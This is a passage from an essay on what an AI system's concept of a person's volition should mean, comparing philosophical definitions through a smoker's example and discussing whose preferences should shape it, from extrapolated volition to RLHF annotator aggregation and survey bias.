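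Frankfurt's definition gives no answer for a wanton, or for the many things people want without ever thinking about wanting them. It seems to give the wrong answer when shame has produced the second-order desire. A gay man who grew up believing that his attraction to men was sinful may wish he did not feel it, yet few people today would conclude that his volition is to live alone. It is also unclear why the second-order desire should take priority. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, mentions the philosopher Michael Smith's argument that if reasons come only from desires, there is no ground for preferring a second-order desire to whichever desire is stronger.

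Full-information theories define a person's good as what they would want if they knew everything relevant. Henry Sidgwick considered the idea in 1874, and Richard Brandt later developed a version in which a desire is rational if it would survive repeated and ideally vivid exposure to all the relevant information available. Nora already has the information, but she doesn't picture a diseased lung each time she opens the packet. If her craving would persist after she had vividly pictured one many times, as a physical dependence might well do, it is rational by Brandt's standard.

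However, the desires a person would have if fully informed can be the wrong ones to satisfy. A LessWrong post by crazy88 and a co-author, comparing these theories with extrapolated volition, gives the example of someone who wants to see a film and needs to look up when it starts. A fully informed version of this person would already know the time and have no wish to look it up. Peter Railton's version (1986) avoids this problem because it concerns what the informed self would want the actual self to want. Nora's informed self would probably want her to want to stop, though perhaps not in the week of her mother's funeral.

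Another candidate is what a person will want later. Yudkowsky suggests that we may prefer that nothing be done in our name that our future selves will predictably regret. This takes account of regrets that nobody feels yet, but the result depends heavily on which future self we consult. Nora will want a cigarette at eleven tomorrow, but when she is seventy and short of breath, she may wish that someone had stopped buying them for her. What she will want at seventy also depends partly on what the system buys now.

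The last candidate is felt reward, or what a person enjoys. Sotala cites research by Kent Berridge that found distinct neural processes for "wanting", in the sense of craving, and "liking", so that some interventions suppress one without affecting the other. Nora might therefore crave the cigarette intensely but hardly enjoy it. Felt reward also leaves out whatever people want beyond their own experience, such as a mother's wish that her children be safe after her death.

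| Candidate definition | What fixes the volition | Verdict for Nora |
|---|---|---|
| Present choice | What she picks | The cigarette |
| Choice corrected for false belief | What she would pick if her beliefs were true | The cigarette |
| Desires she wants to have | The desire that she wants to act on | No cigarette |
| Desires that survive full information (Brandt) | What she would still want after vivid exposure to the facts | The cigarette, if the craving would last |
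| Desires that survive full information (Railton) | What her informed self would want her to want | Probably no cigarette |
| Predicted future desires | What she will want or endorse later | The cigarette tomorrow, probably not at seventy |
| Felt reward | What she enjoys | The cigarette, if she still enjoys it |

Some of these verdicts depend on facts that a system could look into, such as how much pleasure Nora still gets from smoking. If it found out everything about her, the verdicts would become definite, but they would still conflict.

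The improvements a definition assumes can also settle her case. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of Yudkowsky's proposal, describes idealized people who know themselves perfectly and have better self-control or a greater ability to modify themselves. A Nora with better self-control would presumably not smoke. If the assumed improvement were freedom from needless guilt, she might smoke at eleven and enjoy it. Either change would end her inner conflict, and someone has to decide which counts as an improvement.

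### Yudkowsky's three measures

Yudkowsky offers three measures of how far to trust an extrapolated volition, though he calls them ad hoc and expected to replace them. Spread is how unpredictable the volition is. It is low if you will predictably want a banana tomorrow, and higher if there is a 30 per cent chance that you will. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when you would not want the banana if you got it but would complain indignantly if you didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the volition to your present self, and how firm the steps leading to it were. Your actual decision is at distance zero, and at a short distance you would readily agree once you heard the explanation. At a medium distance you would need long education and argument before the volition seemed obvious, and at a long distance you would find it incomprehensible.

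Nora is badly muddled about her eleven o'clock cigarette, since she reproaches herself if she has it and snaps at her colleagues if she doesn't. Whether she will have quit by next year is a question of spread, the uncertainty in the prediction. But concluding that she would rather not want cigarettes requires almost no distance from her present views, because she says so herself.

In Yudkowsky's scheme, distance and spread should weaken a reason for doing something much faster than a reason against it. He thinks an 80 per cent chance that our very distant future selves will put a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't follow, would probably be a good reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes, but perhaps not to encourage everyone to fill their lives with cheesecake. When spread and muddle are too great, a young AI system should leave the problem pending and call a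 programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way, rather than guess.

This caution is sensible, but the measures can't be used to decide between the definitions, because they apply only after somebody has decided how to extrapolate. Nora's present choice is at distance zero, and it has very little spread because she smokes at eleven every day. If the designers picked whichever definition scored best on distance and spread, they would return to treating her present choice as her volition, and the system would buy her cigarettes.

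### Fred and Steve

In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred has decided to kill Steve, and says it is because Steve hurts people and has to be stopped. Yudkowsky imagines looking inside Fred's mind and finding that he believes hatred is never a good reason to kill, and that he hopes to grow one day into a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. His hope to be free of hatred would outlast his belief in celestial beings and grow stronger over the years. The history of his thoughts shows that he wants to kill Steve out of hatred, and that his stated reason is a rationalisation. If Fred hated Steve less, he would reject the plan and be horrified at his earlier self.

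Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition, and calls this a medium-distance conclusion. He adds that if people routinely modified their own minds, we would probably think of Fred's regret much as we think of his regret over the wrong box, and call the distance short. (Whether anyone should help with a murder is a separate matter. Yudkowsky says that he would refuse in any case.)

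The conclusion is surely right, but it can't rest only on what Fred would want if he hated Steve less. If Fred loved his wife less, he might reject his plan to grow old with her, but nobody would infer that his volition is to leave her. The difference is that Fred wants to be rid of his hatred but not of his love. Yudkowsky therefore relies on something close to Frankfurt's definition.

Nothing in that definition guarantees kindness. Suppose Fred means to spare Steve out of pity, but he despises pity and hopes to become a man who feels none. A Fred without pity would regret having let Steve live, so by the same reasoning killing Steve would be part of Fred's volition. Yudkowsky wants to extrapolate the "humane", by which he means what we, being human, wish we were. This works well for the many people who wish they were kinder, but the definition doesn't require anyone to wish that.

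### Can a fully informed self speak for Nora?

Philosophers have worked on full-information theories the longest and have found the most problems with them. *Brandt's Definition of Good* (Velleman, 1988) examines Brandt's definition, which depends on there being an ideally vivid way to present the facts. Nora could learn about the risks from a table of death rates, a photograph of a lung or an afternoon on a hospital ward. All three could be accurate and still leave her with different desires. Brandt can't define the ideal presentation as the one that produces the right desires, because he uses those desires to define what is right.

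Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the whole approach is unworkable. crazy88 and the co-author apply four of that paper's objections to extrapolated volition. An informed self's outlook changes over time, so there are many informed selves, who may give conflicting advice. Choosing one seems arbitrary, and combining them requires a way to weigh one self's preferences against another's.

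The second and third objections concern experience. Sobel holds that some lives can be judged only by living them, and that living one can impair a person's ability to judge the next. The informed self would therefore have to live each life in turn, forget it before starting another, and recover all the memories at the end. Suddenly remembering a life may be too different from living it to allow a sound judgement, and the process might drive the informed self mad. The fourth objection is that an informed self who had experienced much better lives might think the actual person better off dead, much as we might think of ourselves after severe brain damage.

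In reply, crazy88 and the co-author suggest a parliament, an idea they adapt from Nick Bostrom. A system would simulate many versions of Nora, extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths, and some of these would vote and trade with one another over what to do. This gives a way to combine the conflicting advice without anyone needing amnesia. But they admit that no member would have lived all the lives, and that if most of Nora's possible lives would drive her mad, a randomly selected parliament might be made up of mad versions of her.

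Selecting the members is a bigger problem than the last example suggests. A parliament of Noras who had quit smoking would probably cancel the cigarettes, while one drawn from the next five years might order more if she doesn't quit. Choosing the members means choosing a reference class, so the designers still face the original problem.

A better answer to the fourth objection is that an informed self might see Nora's ordinary life as a terrible loss compared with its own because people typically feel a loss about 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as an equal gain. This bias would disappear if the extrapolated Nora scored outcomes directly, and not as gains or losses from her own position. But the designers would then be classing one of Nora's real reactions as an error, and they would need a reason for correcting that reaction and leaving others alone.

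crazy88 and the co-author have a more general defence. A philosopher's definition of a person's good must be right in every case, whereas extrapolated volition is meant as a technique for finding out what is good for people, and a technique need only be accurate enough. This would be a strong reply if there were already something for the technique to be accurate about. For Nora, what that is remains in dispute.

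The philosopher David Enoch made a related point in 2005, which Sobel summarises in his 2009 paper. It makes sense to put a fresh battery in a watch because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and there would be no reason to improve the mechanism. Similarly, if desires are what make things good for a person, Enoch sees no reason to improve the desires first. If we do have a reason, it is because we think the desires track something else.

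Sobel answers that information lets people respond to what an option is really like rather than to a mistaken idea of it. Someone testing which ice cream a person likes best might have them clean their palate between flavours, and might change the order in case a trace of toothpaste affected the first taste. The tester can do this without believing that there is a correct flavour to like. This is a good answer, and it supports correcting the choice of stale cake. But Nora has smoked for years and knows exactly what the cigarette is like, so in her case Sobel's reason for adding information gives no reason to add self-control.

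Connie Rosati, another critic of full-information theories, doubts that the informed self speaks for the actual person. In a review of her article, Norlin (1995) gives the example of a woman who freely tells her friends their faults. Her informed self needs empathy to understand how this feels to them. But if the woman herself lacks empathy, she may not care what an empathetic version of herself advises, any more than someone who hates chocolate has to order chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving self wants it.

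Rosati also argues that the informed self may not be a coherent idea. A person normally needs a particular character to fully appreciate a life of sympathy for others, and a different one to fully appreciate a life of determined insensitivity. An informed self who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she would have no character of her own on which to base a preference.

Norlin thinks that Rosati raises hard problems but doesn't show that such an adviser is impossible, and that whether real people would care about the advice is an empirical question. He adds that her arguments apply only to theories that require a person to know everything about her options, so a theory that required only what the person is capable of knowing might escape them. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers Rosati's separate objection that these theories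 identify people with their current motives and so neglect their ideals about what kind of person to be. Beaulieu would count those ideals among the motives.

Both replies seem right, and together they make the informed self much more like the actual one. This fits the intuition that the standards for judging a life must not be completely alien to the person's own ends. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* attributes that intuition to desire-based theories generally. Nora's adviser would then be a Nora who has thought hard about smoking, still wants to be a non-smoker and remembers what eleven o'clock feels like. She would probably advise against the cigarette, but mainly because of a wish that Nora already has, so full information adds little to Frankfurt's answer in this case.

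### Desires adapted to deprivation

Nora disowns one of her desires, but a person can also endorse desires that grew out of having few options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum for the point that people's preferences adapt to what is available to them, and note that the conditions people adapt to may be oppressive.

Suppose a woman of sixty left school at nine, as every girl in her village did, and says she never wanted more schooling. She knows what schools are like and is content. She doesn't wish she felt differently, and she will probably say the same next year. Whether we go by her choice, her corrected choice, her second-order desires, her likely future desires or her enjoyment, we would conclude that she wants things left as they are. Only the full-information definition might lead to a different conclusion, if learning vividly what she missed would make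 her interested. Yet many people would hesitate to conclude that she never wanted schooling, because she may have stopped wanting it when she found that she couldn't have it. As with the café's cups of tea, agreement among the definitions is weak evidence that any of them is right.

One reply is to extrapolate what she would have wanted if school had been open to her. But that woman would have had a different life from the age of nine, and it isn't clear that her desires should count as the actual woman's volition. It would also be risky for an AI system to discount every desire formed in hardship, since it would then give the least weight to the desires of people with the fewest options. And everyone's desires adapt to limits of some kind. A man who gives up hope of playing football for England at thirty-five hasn't suffered an injustice. To distinguish his case from hers, a system needs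 a view about which limits on a life are unfair, and that view can't be derived from either person's psychology.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't think aiming for informed preferences solves this, because preferences changed by an oppressive environment can be just as informed as they were before. Serving whatever people currently prefer risks shifting or manipulating those preferences. Separating legitimate changes from illegitimate ones would help, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say it isn't obvious how. Another option is to add up a person's preferences at different times, but this requires weights for past, present and future selves and neglects the unity of a single life.

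### What a value learner could infer

A value-learning system could still learn a good deal about Nora before anyone settles the definition. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* proposes inferring some of a person's values from others. If Miriam values not having flu and believes that a vaccine helps, a system can infer that she values the vaccine. It can also predict that a stranger would not want a scorpion in the bedroom, without ever having seen the stranger meet one. The value of an outcome o is its intrinsic value, r(o), plus the difference that the person expects it to make to other outcomes they care about:

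$$V(o)=r(o)+\sum_i \mathrm{Impact}(o,x_i)$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that the relief from a packet of cigarettes is worth 3 to Nora. Lung disease is worth −1,000, and she believes the packet raises her chance of it by 0.001, which contributes −1. Being a non-smoker by next year is worth 50, and she believes the packet lowers her chance of that by 0.1, which contributes −5. The total is 3 − 1 − 5 = −3, so she should not buy the packet, but she does. If the system assumes that people act to get what they value, it has to conclude that she cares less about stopping than she says. Otherwise it must allow that she sometimes acts against her own values, and decide when. Nora has already expressed her values, whereas the method is promising for predicting values that nobody has expressed, such as attitudes to new catastrophes.

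Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to treating preferences as basic. They argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, and that the word "preference" can mean a disposition to choose something, a liking for it or an overall judgement in its favour. They suggest modelling a decision in three stages. Nora first evaluates the cigarette in several ways, perhaps as a relief, a danger and a small defeat. She then weighs these evaluations against one another as far as she can, and finally acts. The model allows for options she can't rank, which is an advantage because a single score would hide the conflict between her evaluations.

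They also conclude that an AI assistant should follow standards suited to its role, which the people affected would negotiate, rather than one user's preferences. This might work well in practice. People could agree that a shopping assistant should buy what its user asks for, and offer help with quitting smoking if she has said she wants it, without agreeing on what her volition is. That agreement is enough for buying cigarettes, but it is less help to a system with wide freedom to act on her behalf, which would need an account of what counts as serving her.

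Sotala suggests that human values are concepts that have become associated with reward. In reinforcement learning, a value function estimates how much reward to expect from a given situation, and he suggests that the brain stores part of its value function in the good or bad feelings attached to these concepts. For Nora, "a cigarette with coffee" might feel good and "being a smoker" bad. These feelings vary with the state of the body. Rats usually avoid intensely salty tastes, but both want and like them when short of salt. Nora's feelings about cigarettes may also change after two hours without nicotine, so the system would have to decide when to assess them.

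Sotala admits that his account doesn't fully explain inner conflict, or why people act against their higher-order desires. He thinks it needs to be combined with models in which separate parts of the mind pursue short-term and long-term reward. He concentrates on liking because wanting without liking seems closer to compulsion to him. He calls this a preliminary conjecture, but it would already exclude a smoker's craving for cigarettes they no longer enjoy from counting as their volition.

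A further proposal treats pleasure and disgust as evidence about a person's values, not as the values themselves. Suppose someone enjoys escamoles, a Mexican dish, then learns that they are ant larvae and feels disgusted. After reflecting, they attribute the disgust to an inborn aversion to insects and partly disregard it as evidence. Statisticians call this "explaining away". Similarly, if the pavement is wet and you learn that the sprinkler was on, you have less reason to think that it rained.

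Nora could explain away the pleasure of smoking in the same way. Suppose a system starts with a 40 per cent probability that she values smoking and, independently, a 50 per cent probability that she has a nicotine dependence. Suppose too that either one is enough to make the cigarette feel good, and that nothing else would. The system observes that it feels good, and then learns that she is dependent:

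$$P(\text{values it}\mid\text{pleasure})=\frac{0.4}{1-0.6\times 0.5}\approx 0.57 \qquad P(\text{values it}\mid\text{pleasure, dependence})=0.4$$

The pleasure raises the probability from 40 to 57 per cent, and the dependence lowers it back to 40. The two pieces of evidence cancel out, so the system is left with only its initial assumption.

Critics of this proposal say that deciding whether a pleasure interferes with a person's values or expresses them is a judgement call, and that two people could disagree about it with no possible evidence to settle the matter. Its defenders reply that some uncertainty about a hidden quantity can remain even when every physical fact is known, and that people who draw different conclusions from similar rewards may have started with different prior assumptions. They also claim only that people reason as though they had real values to discover, and leave open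 whether such values exist. This is a fair defence of the proposal as psychology, but a system that has to shop for Nora needs some basis for its 40 per cent. Presumably it would look at other smokers, and the figure would depend heavily on which ones it chose.

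## Whose volitions should define the concept?

Before an AI system can infer what a particular person wants, it must learn what a volition is, and that concept will depend on whose volitions it learns from. If its designers teach it with a thousand cases of people wanting things, and everyone in those cases is a healthy adult from the same city, the system will learn a concept that fits healthy adults from that city and may then apply it to everybody.

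An AI system can learn the concept of volition from one group of people and serve another. A paediatrician's ideas about what is good for a baby come mostly from adults, and the system could likewise learn from adults what wanting is and then look after infants. If infants were left out of the teaching cases, the system could still look after them, but they would have no influence over what counts as serving them.

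### Shared human nature, or everyone alive today

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, wanted to ground an AI system's goals in what humans have in common. He divides a person into three layers. The panhuman layer consists of the complex adaptations that everyone without a neurological disorder shares. The Gaussian layer consists of quantities that vary along a bell curve, such as the strength of an emotion, and the personality layer contains a particular person's beliefs and ideas. The programmers teach the system, so it will absorb some of their personalities at first. But its final goals should rest only on the panhuman and Gaussian layers, so they would not include, for example, a programmer's belief that everybody should play chess.

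He imagines each person's preference as a cloud, densest around the outcomes they would like best, and overlays all the clouds to find out what people's shared traits favour. Selfish preferences largely cancel out because each one favours a different person, while altruistic preferences reinforce one another. If a million people each want to own the solar system, no owner comes out ahead, but if they all want nobody to starve, that wish comes through strongly.

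Yudkowsky treats fairness in a similar way. Suppose one child wants a whole candy bar and another wants to split it evenly. Giving the greedy child three-quarters would be a compromise, but it wouldn't be fair. He thinks that if 95 per cent of humanity agrees that an even split is fair, the other 5 per cent can't change the result by each claiming the entire solar system.

In June 2002 Anand, a member of a mailing list that discussed the proposal, asked what evidence supported Yudkowsky's claim that altruism builds up like this, and what a "normative" human was supposed to be. Any preference that people share will build up, whether or not it is kind. For instance, people largely agree about which faces are attractive, so a preference for helping good-looking people first might show up in the result about as clearly as a wish to feed the hungry.

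The proposal doesn't require people to agree about much. The system's goals have to be at least as definite as people's existing intuitions, and Yudkowsky thinks at least 95 per cent of people would agree that it must not exterminate humanity to solve a mathematical problem. That rules out some terrible systems, but the same people can still disagree about whether Nora wants her cigarette.

By 2004 Yudkowsky had changed the starting point to all living humans, including their personalities. The system would model people's minds in as much detail as it needed, extrapolate them, and look for agreement. The programmers' opinions would count only as those of a few people among six billion. This version is easier to check because a census can establish who is alive, without a theory of which traits belong to human nature.

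Yudkowsky argues for including everyone with a thought experiment about terrorists. Suppose members of al-Qaeda were building a superintelligence and feared that they might be wrong about what it should do. Yudkowsky asks what advice he would give them, and then follows it himself. He would not want them to extrapolate only Muslims, and they would not want him to extrapolate only people like himself, so both sides would settle for extrapolating all of humanity. This is a good argument for a truce, because enemies could both accept the rule, but it doesn't show that the people now alive have the right idea of what wanting is.

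A small group of distinguished people, such as Nobel prizewinners, would be easier to study and would probably agree with one another more. But winning a prize for chemistry doesn't show that someone is kind, and agreement within such a group may only reflect how similar its members are. Yudkowsky strongly dislikes giving wiser or kinder people more weight, because whoever writes the test of wisdom would be taking over the world by proxy. He adds that if our best people aren't good enough, we would have to extrapolate them further, and in that case we might as well extrapolate everyone.

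### Infants, dementia, chimpanzees and the unborn

"Everyone alive" includes people whose volitions are very hard to extrapolate. A six-month-old baby has no wish to become an adult. Yudkowsky points out that this future is specified only in the baby's genes and expected only by its parents. If a system took the baby's mind alone and made it faster and better informed, the result might be a strange super-infant that never became recognisably human. He suspects most people would want to prevent this. He suggests humanity might require any mind that starts outside an acceptable range to grow into it, much as a six-year-old has to grow up before deciding what to do next.

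That seems right, but it means that adults define the infant's volition. Older children differ because they have opinions. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that about a quarter of the world's population is under fifteen. Leaving them out could bias a system's values, since young people are generally more accepting of gay and transgender people, for example. Baum thinks the damage may be limited if their parents are included. This is plausible when the question is about food or medicine, but less so when a fourteen-year-old is gay and the parents disapprove.

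Dementia raises the question of which version of a person to include. A retired teacher might always have said she would hate to live in a care home, yet seem content in one now that she has Alzheimer's disease. A system that starts from people as they are today would start from her present self. Yudkowsky worries that some people with Alzheimer's or brain damage, if extrapolated alone, might lack the complexity to want what the other 95 per cent would call rescue. The majority could supply that wish for them. In the teacher's case, her own statements from ten years ago could also supply it, if the system counted them.

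Baum observes that excluding violent psychopaths would require someone to define them, and that ideas of madness have changed a great deal over the centuries. The 2001 proposal has the same difficulty. It identifies the panhuman layer by looking at people without neurological disorders, so whoever lists the disorders helps decide what counts as human nature.

Yudkowsky would start with humans and let the majority decide whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees. Humans have a stake in the answer, since we keep chimpanzees in cages. Apart from fairness, including chimpanzees could change which definition of volition fits the teaching cases. A chimpanzee reaching for a banana surely wants it, but it probably has no view about which of its desires it wants to act on. If the cases include many chimpanzees and infants, a definition that requires second-order desires will fit them poorly, and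 one based on choice or enjoyment will fit them well. The second-order definition remains a candidate if all the cases are about reflective adults.

The dead are excluded entirely. Yudkowsky asks whether the past should have a veto over the future, and imagines Americans of 1800 looking at America in 2000. Some would be horrified that slavery had ended, and even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage. He expects the future to shock us in the same way even if it goes well. This is a good reason not to let the dead decide, but it is also a reason not to give the living the final say. He relies on extrapolation to move people beyond the views they start with.

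Future people could vastly outnumber the living, because the Earth should remain habitable for a few billion years. Baum cites research showing that people care less about future generations than about the present one, and concludes that a system that learns only from the living will probably give future generations little weight. *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (Hibbard 2005) proposes combining the happiness of all humans and weighting future happiness heavily. This protects future people's interests without letting them say what those interests are. They couldn't easily do so, because who will exist depends partly on what the system does.

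People could also manipulate who belongs to the reference class. Baum warns in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* that they could use fertility policy or genocide to change what an AI system learns from a society. If the system counts whoever is alive when it learns, a government that controls births and deaths has some control over the concept of volition. Counting only people alive on a set date would remove the incentive after that date but not before it.

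### Can a collective start be undone?

An alternative is to give every individual their own extrapolated wish, with no collective decision. Yudkowsky accepts that this might be a good eventual outcome but argues against starting with it. Programmers would have to define what an individual is and write the rules for how individuals' volitions affect one another, and they would probably get something wrong. Under an individual system, nobody would have the authority to rewrite those rules for everyone, so the mistakes would be permanent. Anyone who is unsure should therefore start with the collective, which can later vote to become individualistic.

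In a dialogue included in the 2004 essay, Christian Rovner objects that a collective could coerce people. Yudkowsky replies that he used to be a strict libertarian but is no longer sure. He says that if libertarianism is correct, his design is wrong even given the one-way argument, and that if the argument ran in the other direction, he would support starting with individuals.

The argument is weaker than it looks, because a collective can also take irreversible steps. Yudkowsky considers what would happen if 80 per cent of people turned out to be selfish even after extrapolation. They might vote to disenfranchise the other 20 per cent, or to make sure that the minority also grew up selfish, and he calls this a real possibility. The 20 per cent would then have no vote to reverse the decision. His main safeguard is a "Last Judge", who may look at the outcome and either approve it or switch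 the system off. That might prevent a catastrophe, but the judge can't restore the minority's votes.

Individuals can sometimes form a collective, as when they found towns or sign treaties, so the argument that they never can is also too strong. But they can't bind those who refuse to join, and infants can't agree to anything. Unanimous agreement to change the rules is practically impossible among billions of people, so the argument still gives some support to starting with a collective. How much depends on whether the majority can be trusted to let people opt out.

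The programmers could build in some protections from the start. Yudkowsky refuses, because he would expect to get at least three wrong if he wrote ten inalienable rights, and because he thinks imposing them would amount to taking over the world. The first reason is less persuasive if a large majority, say 95 per cent, could later amend the rights. The second also applies to majority rule, since the programmers would be imposing that too, and Yudkowsky himself says that handing decisions to humanity is still a decision.

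This last point is central to Baum's criticism. Any system that acts on society's views needs a way to decide whose views to include (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation). Designers can't leave these questions to the system, because its answers will depend on how they set it up. In the United States and elsewhere, women first got the vote because men voted to give it to them. Under the 2004 proposal, chimpanzees and anyone else left out at the start would likewise depend on those already included to admit them.

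Yudkowsky largely accepts this, and adds that different reasonable starting points might lead to different final definitions. He and Baum disagree about how much the choice of starting point matters. It matters less if almost any reasonable electorate eventually includes the people it should. The history of women's suffrage gives some support to this idea, though women spent generations under laws they had no part in making.

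In self-driving cars, a decision about standing can look like a technical one. If engineers have a car learn how fast to drive from its passengers, they give standing to the passengers but not to the people who breathe the exhaust, though they may think they have only chosen a convenient source of data. Baum cites a study that found energy use per mile varied by 13 per cent depending on how such cars were programmed.

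How to measure volitions is even less settled. Hibbard complains that the 2004 essay ridicules his plan to learn from expressions of happiness but assumes that its own system will notice when people scream. He is right that the essay doesn't say how a system would recognise a volition, though his complaint is a little unfair, since the screaming is probably a figure of speech.

If designers ask all of humanity what wanting is because they expect humanity to get it right, they must already have some idea of what getting it right would mean. Baum distinguishes the claim that people deserve a say from the claim that crowds make better decisions. The second claim needs a standard of "better" that doesn't come from the crowd. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, similarly argue that combining people's views only moves the moral choices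 somewhere else, often where they are hard to see.

### What a vote between annotators leaves out

Such choices were hard to see in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method for training chatbots. Annotators compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict which response they will prefer. The company that hires the annotators decides who has standing. It was less obvious how the method combines their views until Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked it out in *Distributional Preference Learning*.

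They call anything that affects people's answers but isn't available to the reward model "hidden context". An annotator's identity is usually hidden, because the training data pool everyone's answers anonymously. In their example, a company trains a chatbot to help American students apply to college. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for students from poor families. The chatbot learns to leave it out, which helps most users slightly and seriously harms those who need the money.

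A simpler case shows the arithmetic. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators slightly prefer response A, which is worth 1 to them, while B is worth 0. The other 40 per cent strongly prefer B, which is worth 10 to them, while A is worth 0. The usual reward model assumes that scores u(A) and u(B) are related to the share of people who prefer A by

$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{e^{u(A)}}{e^{u(A)}+e^{u(B)}}$$

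Because 60 per cent of people prefer A, the model scores it ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher than B. But B has the higher average benefit, at 4 compared with 0.6 for A. If B were worth 1,000 to the people who prefer it, the model would learn the same scores, because the comparisons record only which response each person prefers.

| Annotator pool | Winner of the pairwise vote | Average benefit of A | Average benefit of B |
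|---|---|---|---|
| 60% prefer A, 40% prefer B | A | 0.6 | 4 |
| 30% prefer A, 70% prefer B | B | 0.3 | 7 |

Changing the pool to 30 and 70 per cent reverses the vote but not the ranking by average benefit, which favours B unless more than about 91 per cent of the pool prefers A. The choice of annotators and the rule for combining their preferences therefore have to be considered together. In 2004 Yudkowsky wanted strength of feeling to count, and suggested that a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. A weakness of averaging is that someone has to establish that one person's 10 is ten times another person's 1.

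With more than two responses, the result also depends on which ones people compare. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if the compared pairs are chosen at random, the reward model ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. Suppose we add a response C to the example, and the 60 per cent rank the three A, B, C while the 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with each rival. B wins 40 per cent against A and 100 per cent against C, an average of 70 per cent. B now ranks first, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B and nobody likes C best.

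Annotators who understand this have a reason to lie. If the 60 per cent pretend to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 40 per cent and A wins again. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out this incentive and propose training models to estimate a range of possible scores for each response instead of one number. Their method detected the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness in data that mixed ratings for the two. It can reveal disagreement within the pool of annotators but not what people outside the pool would have said.

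### Everyday picks, life decisions and surveys

Hidden context can also include the occasion on which someone answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues mention preferences that vary with the day of the week, and the 60/40 example also works for one person. Suppose that on 60 evenings out of 100 a woman slightly prefers watching television to phoning her sister, and on the other 40 she badly wants to talk. A system that learns from her choices without knowing which kind of evening it was will infer that she prefers television. If it observed her mostly at weekends, when she feels lonelier, it might infer the opposite.

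Everyday choices are by far the easiest to collect, and they have real consequences, since someone who buys a sandwich has to pay for it and eat it. But many are habits, and they provide little evidence of what a person wants from life. People think much harder about whether to marry or emigrate. They make few such decisions, though, and can't see how the alternative would have turned out. Because everyday choices are so much more common, a system that gave every choice equal weight would learn almost entirely from them.

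Surveys can cover any topic, including decisions that nobody has faced yet, but respondents face no consequences for their answers. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues, 2025) lists several known distortions, such as a tendency to agree with the question's wording and a preference for the first or last option on a list. It also cites a 2024 study by Kirk and colleagues, which found that the preferences people showed in conversations with language models differed from those they had stated in a survey beforehand.

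We can't tell from such a difference which occasion to believe. A man may say in a survey that he would like to see more opera and then watch a detective series every night. He might be trying to impress the interviewer, or he might want to go but be too tired after work. Yudkowsky gives a person's immediate decision some weight, but lets the extrapolated decision override it if the person's future self would be horrified by the immediate one. He hopes that people will eventually grow wise enough for their direct votes to replace the extrapolation. His approach gives priority to considered judgements, which is sensible for decisions about murder or marriage but perhaps excessive for decisions about what to watch on television.

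A practical compromise is for the system to learn from occasions that match the decision. A shopping assistant could learn from shopping, and a system that advises people about moving abroad could learn from those who have thought about moving. This would work for familiar decisions, but a completely new decision has no matching occasions, so the designers have to choose which earlier occasions it most resembles.

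### Should systems stop learning from observed preferences?

Rodemann and colleagues think these problems count against training AI systems on observed human behaviour before release, at least when nobody states the assumptions behind it. They argue that a bigger sample won't remove most of the biases. Suppose that in a population of 1,000, 300 people prefer A and 700 prefer B. If 70 per cent of A's supporters answer the questions but only 20 per cent of B's do, the system gets 210 answers for A and 140 for B, so 60 per cent of the answers favour A even though 70 per cent of the population prefers B. With a population of a million, the percentages would be the same, but the designers would feel much more confident in the result.

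They also describe a dilemma about the reference class. If it covers every environment in which an AI system might operate, a sample of humans is unrepresentative. If it covers only human concerns, the system may not generalise beyond them. This is a reasonable worry about AI for scientific discovery, where human habits of thought can get in the way. It matters less for learning what humans want, because a bias towards humans is desirable there. The dilemma returns if the concept also has to cover chimpanzees.

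AI systems tend to change what people want, which is a problem for sampling too. A language model's earlier answers may affect how someone judges the next one, so the population the designers sampled may want different things by the time the system is in use. This is probably the most serious of the objections for volition, and neither more data nor a better sample of today's population would answer it.

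Rodemann and colleagues prefer to align systems with explicit axioms. Their main example is transitivity, the rule that anyone who prefers x to y and y to z should prefer x to z. People often break this rule even though they agree with it. One method enforces it by inferring some preferences from a person's earlier answers and never asking about those pairs. But suppose a café customer prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea. If the system asks about the first two pairs, it will infer that she prefers tea to cocoa and put tea at the top. If it starts with coffee against cocoa and cocoa against tea, it will put coffee at the top. The axiom shows that something is wrong with her answers, but which answer gets corrected depends on the order of the questions.

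Their experimental evidence is about the quality of text. They compared two ways of choosing each next word from the same language model, GPT2-XL. The first method scored higher on a measure of resemblance to human writing (87 to 83), and the second scored higher on a measure based on coherence and variety (90 to 82). Human judges preferred the second method, and 66 per cent of them found it more coherent. This is a good reason not to assume that people like whatever resembles their own writing. But the judges' verdicts are themselves observed preferences, so the experiment supports using one kind of observation over another and doesn't show that designers can do without observation.

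The case is strongest as a demand that designers disclose whom they asked and what they assumed. Rodemann and colleagues acknowledge that learning from a specific group can work very well for a specific purpose. For example, a company that makes a tool for summarising nurses' notes should ask nurses, because the tool's purpose determines the reference class. A general concept of volition has no such purpose to determine whose volitions should count.

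### Learning the values of groups separately

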